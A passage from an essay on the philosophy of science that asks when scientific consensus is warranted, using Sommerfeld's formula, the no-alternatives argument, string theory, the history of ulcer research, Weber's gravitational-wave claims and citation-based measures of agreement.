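Nobody can dismiss the German physicist Arnold Sommerfeld's prediction in the same way, because it was extremely precise. In 1913 Niels Bohr had pictured the hydrogen atom as an electron circling a nucleus in one of a limited set of orbits. When the electron jumps between orbits, the atom gives off light whose frequency depends on the difference in energy. Bohr's model explained the main lines in hydrogen's spectrum, but high magnification shows that each line is a cluster of finer ones.

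Vickers (2018), in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*, goes through the derivation that Sommerfeld published in 1916. Sommerfeld allowed the orbits to be ellipses and limited them by two rules, in which h is Planck's constant and k and nᵣ are whole numbers:

angular momentum, summed over one full orbit = k × h

momentum towards and away from the nucleus, summed over one full orbit = nᵣ × h

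Under ordinary mechanics, the energy depends only on the sum of k and nᵣ, so orbits of different shapes have the same energy and the lines do not split. Sommerfeld then brought in relativity. An electron on a long, thin ellipse moves faster when it is near the nucleus, and its mass increases with its speed. The ellipse therefore turns slowly, tracing a rosette, and its energy comes to depend slightly on its shape. The result is

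E = mc² × [1 + α²Z² / (nᵣ + √(k² − α²Z²))²]^(−1/2)

where m is the electron's mass at rest, c is the speed of light, Z is the number of protons and α is a constant of about 1/137. For hydrogen's second level, the formula separates the two possible orbits by about one part in 75,000 of the energy that binds the electron.

Friedrich Paschen's measurements seemed to confirm Sommerfeld's formula, and most physicists were satisfied. Then in 1928 Paul Dirac derived the same formula from a quantum theory in which electrons do not follow orbits. His theory gives the electron a property called spin, which physicists now regard as a cause of the splitting of spectral lines. No one had proposed spin when Sommerfeld derived his formula. The physicist Ralph Kronig called the match "perhaps the most remarkable numerical coincidence in the history of physics".

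The success was less complete than the story suggests. The formula gives energy levels, but physicists also needed rules for which jumps between levels occur. They tried six versions of the theory between 1916 and 1926, and none quite matched the observed lines. The wider theory failed for ordinary helium and all heavier atoms. Vickers mentions these failures but does not rely on them, because physicists at the time thought the successes with hydrogen far outweighed them.

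### Which parts of a theory does a prediction support?

Realists, who hold that impressive success is a sign of truth, answer such cases by arguing that a prediction supports only the parts of the theory needed to make it. Alai gives the example of someone who uses the false belief that all swans are white to predict that the next swan in the Italian town of Urbino will be white. The prediction will probably be right, but it requires only the weaker belief that swans in Urbino are white.

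Vickers argues that Sommerfeld's orbits were similarly unnecessary. Adding a half to each whole number in the two quantum rules, as later theory requires, leaves the energy levels of the simpler, non-relativistic atom unchanged, so that part of the derivation did not depend on the exact rules. Vickers then matches the slow turning of Sommerfeld's ellipse to Dirac's spin, because both follow from making the theory obey relativity and play the same mathematical role. On this view, Sommerfeld found a correct abstract structure but attributed it to the wrong objects.

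Many physicists prefer a simpler explanation, that Sommerfeld made two mistakes that happened to cancel. Stefan Keppeler has calculated that, in an approximate version of quantum theory, the effects of the missing halves and the missing spin do cancel. Vickers replies that nobody can take the spin out of Dirac's full theory to check what difference it makes. This means that Keppeler's calculation does not settle the matter, but also that no calculation of this kind can prove Vickers right.

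The parts of a theory that produce its successful predictions are usually easiest to identify after the theory has failed, which is a problem for anyone judging a current theory. Alai thinks that in general we can identify them only in hindsight. Vickers concedes that nobody in 1916 could have cleanly separated the mathematics from the orbits, and claims only that confidence in the mathematics should have risen much more than confidence in the orbits. In *Understanding the selective realist defence* (2017), he argues that realists can answer historical cases by showing that certain parts did not deserve belief, without saying which parts did. That may be enough to defend realism, but it would not have helped a physicist in 1920 who wanted to know whether electrons have orbits.

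Sometimes people can tell in advance which parts of a theory a successful prediction supports. This works best when someone has already proposed another way to get the same prediction. Hess thought that the ocean crust was mantle rock altered by water, while his colleague Robert Dietz thought it was lava from underwater eruptions. Symmetrical stripes require rock that becomes magnetised at the ridge and then moves away, but not Hess's account of how the rock got there. A careful reader in 1966 could therefore have accepted that the sea floor spreads and left the origin of the crust open. Direct examination later showed that Dietz was right about the crust.

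### What the rivals forbid

A successful prediction favors one theory over another only if the other predicts something different. Hayford and Bowie's precise results supported the general idea that mountains float. They had used John Henry Pratt's version of that idea, in which the rock beneath mountains is lighter, rather than George Airy's, in which the crust beneath them is thicker. American geologists came to treat the results as proof of Pratt's version, although nobody had shown that Airy's would have done worse. They then used this supposed proof as an argument against continental drift, which helped to produce the premature agreement.

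Philosophers have built this comparison into the definition of novelty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation* credits Jarrett Leplin with a uniqueness condition, under which a result counts as novel for a theory only if no rival gives a reason to expect it. The evidence is stronger still if the rivals rule the result out. The theory that the sea floor stayed still gave no reason to expect symmetrical stripes, but someone might have explained them in another way. A fault that had simply pushed a ridge apart could not slip in the direction Sykes found. Suppose a result has a one in 20 chance under a rival that gives no reason to expect it. Under a rival that rules it out, observers could report it only by mistake, and suppose the chance of that is one in 200. The likelihood ratio against the second rival is then ten times as large.

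Meckel's prediction fails this test. Von Baer, who had seen the gill slits, argued in 1828 that human embryos resemble the embryos of fish and never pass through the form of an adult fish. His view fitted the slits at least as well as Meckel's did. The success of Sommerfeld's formula did count against the version of Bohr's atom without relativity, in which the lines do not split, but it could not count against Dirac's later theory, which gives the same energy levels as the formula. Physicists who wanted to know whether electrons travel in orbits could learn more from ordinary helium, where the old theory gave the wrong answer, than from another match with hydrogen.

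## When can a field claim to have ruled out the alternatives?

Researchers can compare a theory only with rivals that somebody has proposed and taken seriously. When they say that their theory has no serious alternative, they may have tested the rivals and refuted them, as seismologists refuted the idea that a fault had pushed an ocean ridge apart. They may instead have dismissed a rival without an adequate test, meaning one that would probably have favoured the rival if the rival were true. Or nobody may have thought of the right rival.

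In what philosophers call eliminative inference, someone concludes that a theory is right because its competitors have failed. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, quotes the French physicist Pierre Duhem's worry about it: "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?"

However thoroughly researchers refute the known rivals to a theory, they still have to decide how much probability to reserve for theories nobody has thought of. Suppose a field gives its favoured theory a probability of 0.4, two known rivals 0.3 and 0.2, and all the unknown theories together 0.1. It then refutes both rivals with results that the favoured theory and the unknown ones make equally likely. The favoured theory rises to 0.8, but the unknown theories also double, to 0.2, so the odds between them are still 4 to 1. If the field had started with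 0.4 for the unknown theories and 0.1 for each rival, refuting both rivals would have raised the favoured theory only to 0.5.

### Darwin's gemmules

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists should leave a lot of room for theories they haven't thought of. He claims scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory after considering only one or a few candidates, when a radically different theory fitted the same evidence equally well. He counts only alternatives that a later scientific community adopted, so his argument doesn't rely on far-fetched inventions.

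One of Stanford's cases, examined in *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, is the theory of inheritance that Charles Darwin published in 1868. Darwin proposed that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, which he called gemmules, and that these collect in the reproductive organs and grow into the same parts in the offspring. On this theory, a father's nose helps to cause his daughter's nose. Stanford argues that Darwin overlooked a possible common cause. Both noses may develop from hereditary material that passes down the family, and to which the father's nose contributes nothing. Francis Galton proposed a theory of this kind within a decade, and modern genetics supports him on this point.

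Votsis, reviewing the book, objects that its main evidence is too small a sample to support conclusions about the whole history of science. The sample is three nineteenth-century theories of inheritance, by Darwin, Galton and August Weismann. Darwin called his theory a provisional hypothesis, and it never became a consensus. His case is good evidence that an excellent scientist can miss a serious alternative, but weaker evidence that a whole field can miss one for decades.

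Defenders of current science reply that modern fields search more thoroughly for alternative theories. Thousands of trained people now work on questions that a few gentlemen once studied in their spare time, and anyone who finds a better theory can become famous. Stanford answers that professional careers, peer review and large projects also make scientists more cautious about unusual theories.

The reply is convincing only if the extra people consider different theories. A thousand researchers with the same training may overlook the same ones, just as a thousand measurements with a shared error are only as informative as a few independent ones. It also matters whether the range of possible answers is known in advance. Human cells must have some whole number of chromosomes, so anyone in 1950 could have conceived of 46. The possible mechanisms of inheritance were much harder to foresee, and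 nobody in 1868 could have listed them all.

### The no-alternatives argument

If researchers search hard for an alternative and fail to find one, the failure itself may be evidence. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, try to prove that it can be. They ask whether a theory is "empirically adequate", meaning consistent with all past and future observations, and use four variables:

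- T: the theory is empirically adequate.
- Y: the number of alternatives that meet the field's theoretical requirements, fit the existing data and make different predictions about future experiments.
- D: the difficulty of the problem, which also covers how clever the researchers are and what instruments and mathematics they have.
- F: the researchers have not found an alternative.

They count two theories as different only if they make different predictions and solve the problem in different ways, so changing the value of one parameter does not create a new theory.

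F has no direct connection with T, because a theory of gravity implies nothing about what physicists will manage to think of. The connection runs through Y. If few alternatives exist, researchers are more likely to find none, and the theory they already have is more likely to be the right one. The proof needs five assumptions:

- For anyone who already knew how many alternatives exist, the failure to find one would be no further evidence about the theory.
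- The number of alternatives is independent of the difficulty of the problem.
- More alternatives never make failure more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
- More alternatives never make the theory more likely to be adequate.
- For at least two numbers of alternatives that are both possible, the smaller one makes both failure and adequacy more likely.

Let yᵢ be the probability that there are i alternatives, tᵢ the probability that the theory is adequate in that case, and fᵢ the probability that researchers find none, averaged over difficulty. Then

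P(T given F) − P(T) = Σ yᵢyₖ(tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢ − fₖ) / P(F)

where the sum covers every pair of possible numbers, with i smaller than k. The third and fourth assumptions mean that neither bracket can be negative, and the fifth means that at least one term is above zero. Failing to find an alternative therefore raises the probability that the theory is adequate. Dawid and colleagues prove that this holds even for someone who suspects there are infinitely many alternatives, unless that person is certain of it.

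### How much does the failure show?

The theorem guarantees some increase, but the increase may be tiny. Suppose there are either no alternatives or nine, with equal probability, and the theory is adequate with probability 0.9 if there are none and 0.1 if there are nine. Before the search, its probability is 0.5. The result of an unsuccessful search depends on how likely the researchers were to miss all nine:

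| Chance of missing all nine alternatives | Probability that the theory is adequate after the failure |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.63 |
| 95% | 0.51 |

A longer search is less likely to miss all nine alternatives. A brief search with a 2% chance of finding each one would miss them all 83% of the time, whereas a long search with a 30% chance of finding each would do so only 4% of the time. These figures assume that finding each alternative is independent of finding the others. If everyone shares an assumption that excludes all nine, even a very long search could find none of them.

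Difficulty has a similar effect. Suppose a field thinks its problem is equally likely to be manageable, with a 5% chance of missing every alternative, or too hard, with a 95% chance. Finding no alternative raises the probability of its theory from 0.5 to 0.63, but raises the probability that the problem is too hard from 0.5 to 0.65. Dawid and colleagues accept that failing to find an alternative may support the conclusion that the problem is too hard more strongly than it supports the theory.

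The effect also depends on the starting probabilities. The philosopher Tushar Menon has argued that it is large only if they are implausible. In the example, if the chance that there are no alternatives starts at 1%, even the search with a 5% chance of missing everything raises the theory's probability only from about 0.11 to 0.23. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the necessary starting probabilities are plausible in a successful field. His earlier paper with Hartmann and Sprenger suggests why. If similar theories in the same programme have made successful novel predictions, then probably few alternatives existed in those cases, and perhaps few exist in the new one. The argument is therefore strongest in fields that already have a good record.

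Critics have also questioned the proof. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, singles out the assumption that difficulty and the number of alternatives are independent, and proves a more general theorem. The assumption looks doubtful, since strict requirements can leave few possible theories and also make those few hard to find. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof begs the question, because it can't persuade an empiricist who doesn't already accept this sort of evidence. That may be true, but many working scientists do accept such evidence. From the 1980s, particle physicists were confident that only something like the Higgs mechanism could account for their data. Experimenters found the expected Higgs particle in 2012. The physicists had been careful to claim only that the general mechanism had no alternative,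 and did not particularly trust any one version of it.

### String theory

String theory replaces point-like particles with tiny vibrating strings, and physicists hope it will unite gravity with the other forces. Its characteristic effects probably appear only at energies far beyond the reach of any experiment, yet many physicists trust it. In *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013), Dawid tried to explain why. According to *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021), he gives three arguments:

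- Nobody has found another consistent theory of all the fundamental interactions.
- The theory unexpectedly explains things that its authors did not build it to explain, such as the entropy of black holes.
- Physicists backed some earlier theories because they knew of no satisfactory alternative, and experiments later confirmed those theories.

*Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) notes that Dawid wants at least two of these arguments to be used together before they count for much. It calls unconceived alternatives the obvious weakness of the first argument.

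The physicist Carlo Rovelli objects in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016) that string theory has alternatives. He works on one of them, loop quantum gravity, so he has an interest in the answer. Loop quantum gravity is mainly a quantum theory of gravity and does not try to unite gravity with the other forces, so it is a rival only if an acceptable theory does not have to cover every interaction. A field can always exclude rivals by adding requirements, so string theorists would need independent reasons to think that nature has a single theory of everything.

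Two books from 2006 raised other objections. In *The Trouble with Physics*, Lee Smolin, who helped develop loop quantum gravity, argued that string theorists' hold on jobs and funding had left too few people working on other approaches. If he is right, physicists have searched for alternatives much less thoroughly than the size of their field suggests, so their failure to find one is weaker evidence that none exists. In *Not Even Wrong*, Peter Woit argued that string theory makes no testable predictions. This objection most weakens the argument from past successes. Experimenters tested general relativity within four years and found support for the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, within about a decade. String theorists have worked for several decades without a comparable test, so those earlier theories are poor precedents for theirs.

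The argument from unexpected explanation is stronger, because nobody designed string theory to give the entropy of black holes. But physicists have calculated that entropy from other theories and have never measured it, so the result shows only that string theory agrees with those theories.

Daniele Oriti, another quantum gravity physicist, observes in *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) that careful scientists rarely say a theory has no alternative. They usually call it the best of the alternatives or, with some disappointment, the only option left. He thinks a variety of competing theories, combined with unexpected explanations, supports a theory better than a lack of competitors does. This fits the theorem, since a field can hardly search for alternatives unless some of its members spend years developing them.

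Rovelli accepts that arguments like Dawid's are useful for a preliminary appraisal of a theory, but thinks they are too weak to make it reliable. He adds that experimental results have dramatically lowered the probability of string theory. The Large Hadron Collider, for instance, has not found the supersymmetric particles many string theorists had hoped for. The particles could be too heavy for the collider to produce, so their absence does not refute the theory. String theory still has no direct experimental test, and the dispute is still about how much the indirect arguments can support. They seem strong enough to justify a research agenda, but far too weak to show that the theory should be accepted as true.

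### Ulcers before 1954

The researchers who dismissed the bacterial theory of ulcers already knew about it. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, report that microscopists had identified bacteria from stomach ulcers by 1875. In 1907 and 1908 Fenton Turck blamed *Bacillus coli*, and from 1915 Edward Rosenow blamed streptococci, which he thought spread through the blood from infected teeth and tonsils. Other researchers could not reproduce either man's results. These failures were good evidence against those bacteria but did little to rule out others.

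In 1940 Stone Freedberg and Louis Barron used a silver stain on tissue from stomach operations and found spiral bacteria in 37% of the specimens. They rarely found any in patients who had only duodenal ulcers, and in other cases the bacteria were usually close to diseased tissue. A sensible reader could have concluded that the bacteria were colonising existing damage.

The acid theory, meanwhile, led to treatments. In 1943 Lester Dragstedt and a colleague introduced an operation that cut the nerve responsible for acid secretion. It seemed to work, and remained the most effective ulcer treatment until the late 1970s. Many doctors also blamed stress, especially after ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War.

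Radomski and colleagues found strong evidence that researchers had largely dropped the bacterial theory of peptic ulcers before Palmer published anything about it, although Miller and many other philosophers hold that his 1954 paper ended the theory. Of the 162 articles they analysed on the causes of peptic ulcers, published from 1943 to 1953, 145 contained the letters "acid", but only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail. They searched only one database and only articles in English, and a word count can't show why researchers ignored a theory.

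### A thousand biopsies with the same blind spot

Palmer's three-page paper *Investigation of the Gastric Mucosa Spirochetes of the Human* (1954) then appeared to settle the matter. Palmer had taken samples of stomach lining from 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy, and found no spiral bacteria. Doctors now think about half the population carried the bacteria at the time.

The usual explanation for Palmer's result is his stain, which made spiral bacteria easy to overlook but not invisible. He used haematoxylin and eosin, the routine stain for tissue, although Freedberg and Barron, whom he cited, had warned that it was unsuitable. In 1984 Rollason, Stone and Rhodes found spiral bacteria in 42.6% of 310 biopsies. They described the bacteria as faint under the routine stain, but could still see them, often in large numbers, in the necks and bases of the glands.

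A rough calculation suggests that something else was wrong too. Even if only 30% of Palmer's subjects had carried the bacteria, and he had missed 95% of these cases at random, he should have found about 18. The chance of finding none would have been less than one in ten million. Whatever went wrong must have affected nearly every sample, so studying more people would not have prevented it. He may have been looking for something different and disregarded the bacteria he saw, but nobody knows.

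Palmer could have tested his method on stomach tissue from dogs, which anatomists had known since 1893 often have spiral bacteria in their stomachs. If he had found none there either, he would have learned that his method could not detect them. Scientists call this check a positive control. Without one, he could not tell whether the stomachs he examined had no bacteria or his method had failed to show them.

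### From a correlation to a cause

Researchers kept seeing the bacteria after 1954. In 1975 Howard Steer and Duncan Colin-Jones observed them in 80% of patients with gastric ulcers but identified them as *Pseudomonas*, possibly a contaminant, and the finding attracted little interest.

Better instruments made the next step easier. PathologyOutlines' *Helicobacter pylori, a carcinogen of gastric cancer* explains that pathologists had no good-quality stomach biopsies until flexible endoscopes arrived in the 1970s. Robin Warren's hospital in Perth, Australia, had one by 1979, and he began to notice curved bacteria on inflamed stomach lining. In 1982 he and Barry Marshall examined 100 patients who came in for endoscopy. Their first 34 attempts to grow the bacteria failed, probably because the laboratory threw the culture plates away after two days. They succeeded when a plate stayed in the incubator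 for six days over Easter.

Marshall and Warren (1984), in *Unidentified curved bacilli in the stomach of patients with gastritis*, reported bacteria in 58 of 100 patients, including all 13 with duodenal ulcers and 18 of the 22 with gastric ulcers. The bacteria were present in 38 of 40 patients with actively inflamed stomach lining, but in only 2 of 31 with no inflammation. The association remained when they excluded everyone with an ulcer, so the bacteria were not simply moving into existing ulcers. They also had an answer to the objection that stomach acid would kill bacteria. These bacteria lived underneath the mucus, where it is nearly neutral, and some earlier researchers had missed them by culturing only stomach juices.

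Marshall and Warren admitted that a study of this kind could not prove cause and effect. Inflammation might have made the stomach more hospitable to bacteria. Marshall's experiment on himself in 1984 gave him gastritis, but not an ulcer. Doctors still had reason for doubt. A 1986 medical dictionary put infection last in its list of causes, with a question mark.

Treatment offered a better test. If the bacteria cause ulcers, killing them should stop the ulcers from returning, but if they only colonise damaged tissue, killing them should make little difference. For about five years the results were unclear, because the available drugs cleared the infection in only about a quarter of patients. Trials by three groups, published in 1987, 1990 and 1992, then found that ulcers seldom came back once the infection had gone. Bismuth, a common ingredient of the treatments, might have protected the stomach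 in some other way, but by 1994 doctors could also clear most infections with combinations that contained no bismuth.

In February 1994 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked a panel of people who had not taken sides to assess the evidence. The panel's consensus statement, *Helicobacter pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease* (1994), called the fall in recurrence after treatment the strongest evidence that the bacteria cause ulcers. Fewer than 10% of successfully treated patients had another ulcer within a year. The panel recommended antimicrobial drugs, along with acid-reducing ones, for every infected patient with an ulcer.

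The panel kept its conclusions narrow. Most infected people never develop an ulcer, so other factors had to play a part. The panel advised against routinely treating people who had no ulcer and found too little evidence to recommend treatment to prevent stomach cancer. The 1994 agreement was warranted because by then doctors had removed the suspected cause and seen the ulcers stop returning.

Most of the ten years between the 1984 paper and the consensus statement went into collecting evidence that doctors needed. The delay before 1979 is harder to defend. In 1954, most ulcer researchers had good reason to work on acid, which they could treat, but no good reason to believe that bacteria played no part. The silver stain was already available, but hardly anyone was using it to look for bacteria.

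### What a search has to show

Both string theory and the ulcer case suggest that a field should have answers to several questions before it cites the absence of rivals as evidence:

- How many people looked, and for how long? If only four papers in 162 mention a theory, the other 158 are not evidence against it.
- Would the method have found the rival if it were right? Palmer needed a positive control to answer this.
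- Did the failures count against the general idea or only one version of it? Turck and Rosenow had each tried a single kind of bacterium.
- Are the requirements for a rival justified? String theory has more competitors if an alternative doesn't have to explain every force.
- Did the people searching start from different assumptions?

A field can also roughly estimate how many alternatives it has missed with a method ecologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Similarly, two groups of researchers could separately list every explanation they can think of for the same data. If each group lists six and five appear on both lists, the estimated total is 6 × 6 / 5, or about seven, and the groups have probably found nearly all of them. If only one appears on both, the estimated total is 36, of which the groups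 have found 11.

The method assumes that the groups think independently and that every explanation is equally easy to find. People with the same training tend to think of the same things, so their lists overlap more and the estimate is too low. The second group should therefore come from outside the field, or at least from a different school within it. In the 1950s, for example, a list of possible causes of ulcers from infectious disease specialists would have been more informative than another list from gastroenterologists.

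## Does a social explanation of agreement discredit it?

Finding a social cause for a consensus does not settle whether the consensus is warranted, though people who distrust one often look for such causes and think it does. Ulcer researchers agreed on the acid theory partly because drug companies sold antacids and eminent doctors had built careers on stomach acid. The later agreement on bacteria had social causes too. A hospital in Perth could afford a flexible endoscope, somebody paid for the drug trials, and a government panel told doctors what to prescribe.

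### The symmetry principle

In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), the Edinburgh sociologist David Bloor turned this observation into a rule. Under his symmetry principle, sociologists should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause, instead of attributing true beliefs to reason and false ones to society.

Le Verrier inferred the planets Neptune and Vulcan by the same methods. Only Neptune exists, but this can't explain why he believed in it, since he formed each belief before anyone had reported seeing that planet.

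Bloor expected observation and other non-social causes to work alongside social ones in producing beliefs, and he did not claim that all beliefs are equally good. He also wanted sociologists to apply the principle to their own theories, so he could hardly say that a social cause discredits a belief without discrediting his own theory too.

Laudan thought sociologists should explain a belief only when its rational merits could not. In *The Pseudo-Science of Science?* (1981), he nevertheless agreed that the truth of a belief does not help explain it. But he denied that rational and irrational beliefs come about in the same way. Someone who weighs the evidence and someone who copies a patron reach their beliefs through different processes, and a good explanation should mention the difference.

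Laudan seems right about this, and the difference matters for judging whether a consensus is premature. Bloor's principle implies that having a social cause doesn't by itself make an agreement unjustified, because every agreement has social causes. But the principle doesn't help anyone decide which of those causes are worrying.

### Causes that would have worked anyway

A social cause discredits an agreement to the extent that it would have produced the same agreement if the claim were false. Fear of the Gulag would have kept Soviet biologists loyal to Lysenko regardless of how his methods performed on farms. A cash prize for refuting a theory is also a social cause, but it rewards only a successful refutation, so it tends to break up agreement on a false theory.

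The likelihood ratio of an agreement shows how much damage the first kind of cause does. Suppose that, left to the evidence, a field would agree on a claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.05 if it were false. Let s be the probability that some social cause fixed the outcome whatever the evidence. Then

likelihood ratio = [s + (1 − s) × 0.8] / [s + (1 − s) × 0.05]

The ratio is 16 if there is no such cause, 5.7 if there is a one in ten chance of one, and 1.7 if the chance is even. It never falls below 1, so a cause of this kind can make an agreement worthless as evidence but can't turn it into evidence against the claim.

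Agreement can be worthless as evidence for a claim even when there is good evidence for it. The historian Robert Proctor describes an example in *The Nazi War on Cancer* (1999). The Nazi regime opposed smoking for ideological reasons and supported research on its harms. In 1939 and 1943, German researchers compared lung cancer patients with other people and found more heavy smokers among the patients. An outsider had good reason to discount what German doctors said about tobacco under that regime, but anyone could examine the comparisons. In 1950, British and American researchers who did not share the ideology reported the same link.

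The German case also suggests how to apply the test. Since we can't rerun history with the claim false, we can look for a place or period in which the suspected cause was absent or favoured the opposite answer, and check whether researchers there reached the same conclusion.

### Solomon's rule

Solomon builds social causes into her account of good science instead of trying to remove them. In *Social Empiricism* (2001) she calls anything that inclines a scientist towards a theory a "decision vector". Empirical decision vectors attract people to theories that have had empirical success. Non-empirical ones include pride, ideology and even a preference for simple theories.

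As Miller describes Solomon's account, empirical decision vectors should be spread among theories in proportion to their empirical successes. If one theory has three quarters of the successes and its rival has one quarter, the rival's successes should still attract a fair share of scientists. Everyone should therefore converge on a single theory only when it has all the successes. When one theory does have them all, Solomon allows the non-empirical vectors to be distributed in any way, so even vain and ambitious scientists can reach a good consensus.

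She thinks this rarely happens, because unrelated influences often favour one theory while its rivals get less attention than they deserve. She therefore regards dissent as normal in science and doesn't treat consensus as its goal. In later work she is suspicious of organised consensus-building, which in her view helps to publicise and legitimise conclusions but doesn't speed up discovery or strengthen the support for them. The 1994 panel on ulcers fits that description well, since the trials that justified its conclusion were already over when it met.

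Her rule gives sensible results in some earlier cases. It implies that American geologists should not have abandoned continental drift in the 1940s, because the theory explained the shared fossils and the traces of ancient ice. The rule is harder to apply to ulcers in 1994, because the result depends on how one counts the fact that acid-reducing drugs heal ulcers. One could count it as a success for the acid theory, or say that the bacterial theory explains it too, because acid harms tissue that bacteria have damaged.

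Read literally, the rule is also too strict for claims. The Titius–Bode law succeeded for Uranus where no rival did, but astronomers who gave it up after it failed for Neptune did not agree too soon. The rule makes more sense for agendas, Solomon's main subject. A field can reasonably accept a theory that has 95% of the successes and still want a few people to investigate what explains the other 5%.

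Critics mostly object that Solomon says too little about how a community could follow her advice. According to Miller, Alison Wylie argued in 2006 that the social factors that spoil discussion, such as differences in status, will also spoil the distribution of decision vectors. A community that ignores low-status critics will probably also have too few researchers working on low-status theories. Longino added that an account of consensus should help people decide whom to trust in a dispute, and that Solomon can't do this without analysing how decision vectors affect the way scientists work together. These are good objections to using the account as a guide for running a field, but they matter less to an outsider looking back at an agreement, who can still ask whether a rival theory had successes that nobody was following up.

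### Joseph Weber's gravitational waves

Around 1970, physicists had to decide whether the American physicist Joseph Weber had detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space that general relativity predicts. Two scholars who have studied how physicists decided disagree about whether the evidence was enough to settle the question.

Weber's detector was a large aluminium cylinder hung in a vacuum, with crystals glued around its middle to turn tiny vibrations into electrical signals. A passing gravitational wave should make the bar ring, but so does heat. Weber therefore ran one detector in Maryland and another near Chicago, about 1,000 kilometres away, and looked for moments when both responded. In 1969 he announced that they responded together more often than expected by chance. The excess disappeared when he shifted one record in time relative to the other, as it should if the two detectors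 were picking up the same events.

Theorists were puzzled, because waves that strong would have required the galaxy to lose mass at an implausible rate. Other physicists built detectors, and by 1975 groups in the United States, Britain, West Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union had found nothing. Nearly everyone concluded that Weber was wrong.

The British sociologist Harry Collins interviewed many of the people involved and argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that they faced an "experimenters' regress". Physicists needed a good detector to know whether gravitational waves were hitting the earth. They could tell whether a detector was good only by seeing whether it gave the right result, but they could not know the right result until they knew whether the waves were there. Weber could therefore say that his critics' detectors were not good enough, and the critics could say the same about his.

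Physicists usually test whether a detector works by calibrating it, which means feeding in a known signal to see whether the apparatus registers it. Weber's critics calibrated their gravitational-wave detectors with electrical pulses. Collins replied that this assumes the pulses resemble gravitational waves, which was part of the dispute. He thought the experiments alone could not settle it. He gave much of the credit for settling it to Richard Garwin of IBM, who had built a small detector and attacked Weber's results in print and at conferences until they lost their credibility.

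The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin answered in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994), relying mainly on published papers and conference proceedings. He argued that physicists had ordinary reasons for rejecting Weber's claim:

- Weber's computer program contained a mistake that had produced nearly all the coincidences on one of his tapes.
- He reported coincidences between his own detector and one run by David Douglass at the University of Rochester. The two laboratories had set their clocks to different time zones, so the "simultaneous" events were really about four hours apart.
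- He seemed to have varied the threshold above which a signal counted, and Garwin's group showed by simulation that choosing thresholds afterwards could create an excess out of noise.
- His critics' method of analysis found the calibration pulses much better than his did. Weber replied that real waves might have a different shape, so some of the critics also tried his method on their own data, and still found nothing.

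The mistake about time zones seems the most damaging, because it meant that Weber had accidentally run a negative control and found a signal where there should have been none. Palmer's search for stomach bacteria had a different flaw, the lack of a positive control.

Collins replied, correctly, that none of this forced anyone to a conclusion. Weber had an answer to each criticism and defended his results until he died in 2000. But this shows only that a determined person can always keep defending a claim. Physicists did not need proof to judge that Weber's claim was very probably false. Each of his answers required another special assumption, such as waves of an unexpected shape, and none of these assumptions led to a success elsewhere.

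Garwin's campaign was a real social cause of the agreement, and it probably ended the dispute sooner. It almost certainly would not have worked if Weber had been right, because the other groups would then have seen the coincidences too. They had a strong incentive to report them, since confirming the first detection of gravitational waves would have made a physicist's career. The agreement that Weber had not detected waves therefore seems warranted. It also did not stop physicists from building better detectors, and in 2015 the LIGO observatory detected waves far too weak for Weber's bars to have registered.

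### Detecting agreement in citations

Collins and Franklin each spent years on one dispute. Publication records let researchers look for social causes across thousands of papers, but citations and collaborations may reflect agreement, dependence or error, which are easy to confuse.

Shwed and Bearman's *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010) measures agreement by how citations cluster. The idea is that a divided field contains camps that mostly cite their own members, and that these divisions matter less to the whole network as the field comes to agree. The measure is modularity, the share of citations that stay within a cluster minus the share expected if people cited at random. If a field has two equal camps and 80% of citations stay inside a camp, the modularity is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If people cite the other camp as often as their own, the modularity is zero.

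According to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, they tried the method on six questions that scientists now consider settled, including whether smoking causes cancer and whether coffee does. They also tried it on two questions they treated as contested, whether mobile phones cause cancer and whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is linked to autism. These eight hand-picked cases illustrate the method but are too few to estimate how often it would be wrong.

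The cases followed three patterns. In some fields, such as climate research, divisions kept closing and reopening as answers led to new questions. Research on smoking in the 1950s kept returning to the same questions. In the literature on autism and vaccines, the level of division stayed flat, because researchers kept answering outside criticism that they considered irrelevant. This last pattern shows that a question can be hotly contested in public while the scientists who study it are not divided.

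In *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, Shwed and Bearman (2012) replied to Bruggeman and colleagues, who wanted the method to separate approving citations from critical ones. They argued that these critics had misunderstood what the clusters were for. Experts would also have to decide which citations are critical, and they often belong to one of the camps, so this change would destroy the neutrality that was the purpose of the method.

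Both sides have a point. The neurologist Steven Greenberg classified by hand 675 citations on one claim about a muscle disease and found that 636 were supportive and only 21 were critical. Shwed and Bearman's assumption that a citation usually signals agreement would have held there. But Greenberg also found that the few critical results had almost disappeared from the literature, so a method that measures division would have classified the field as united without showing how it became so.

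### How a claim can spread without new data

The claim concerned sporadic inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease. Many specialists believed that muscle fibres in these patients produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the fibres. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) collected every statement of this belief in the English-language papers indexed by PubMed, the main medical database. He found 242 papers that stated it and traced which earlier papers each one cited in support. A colleague checked his reading of 17% of the 242.

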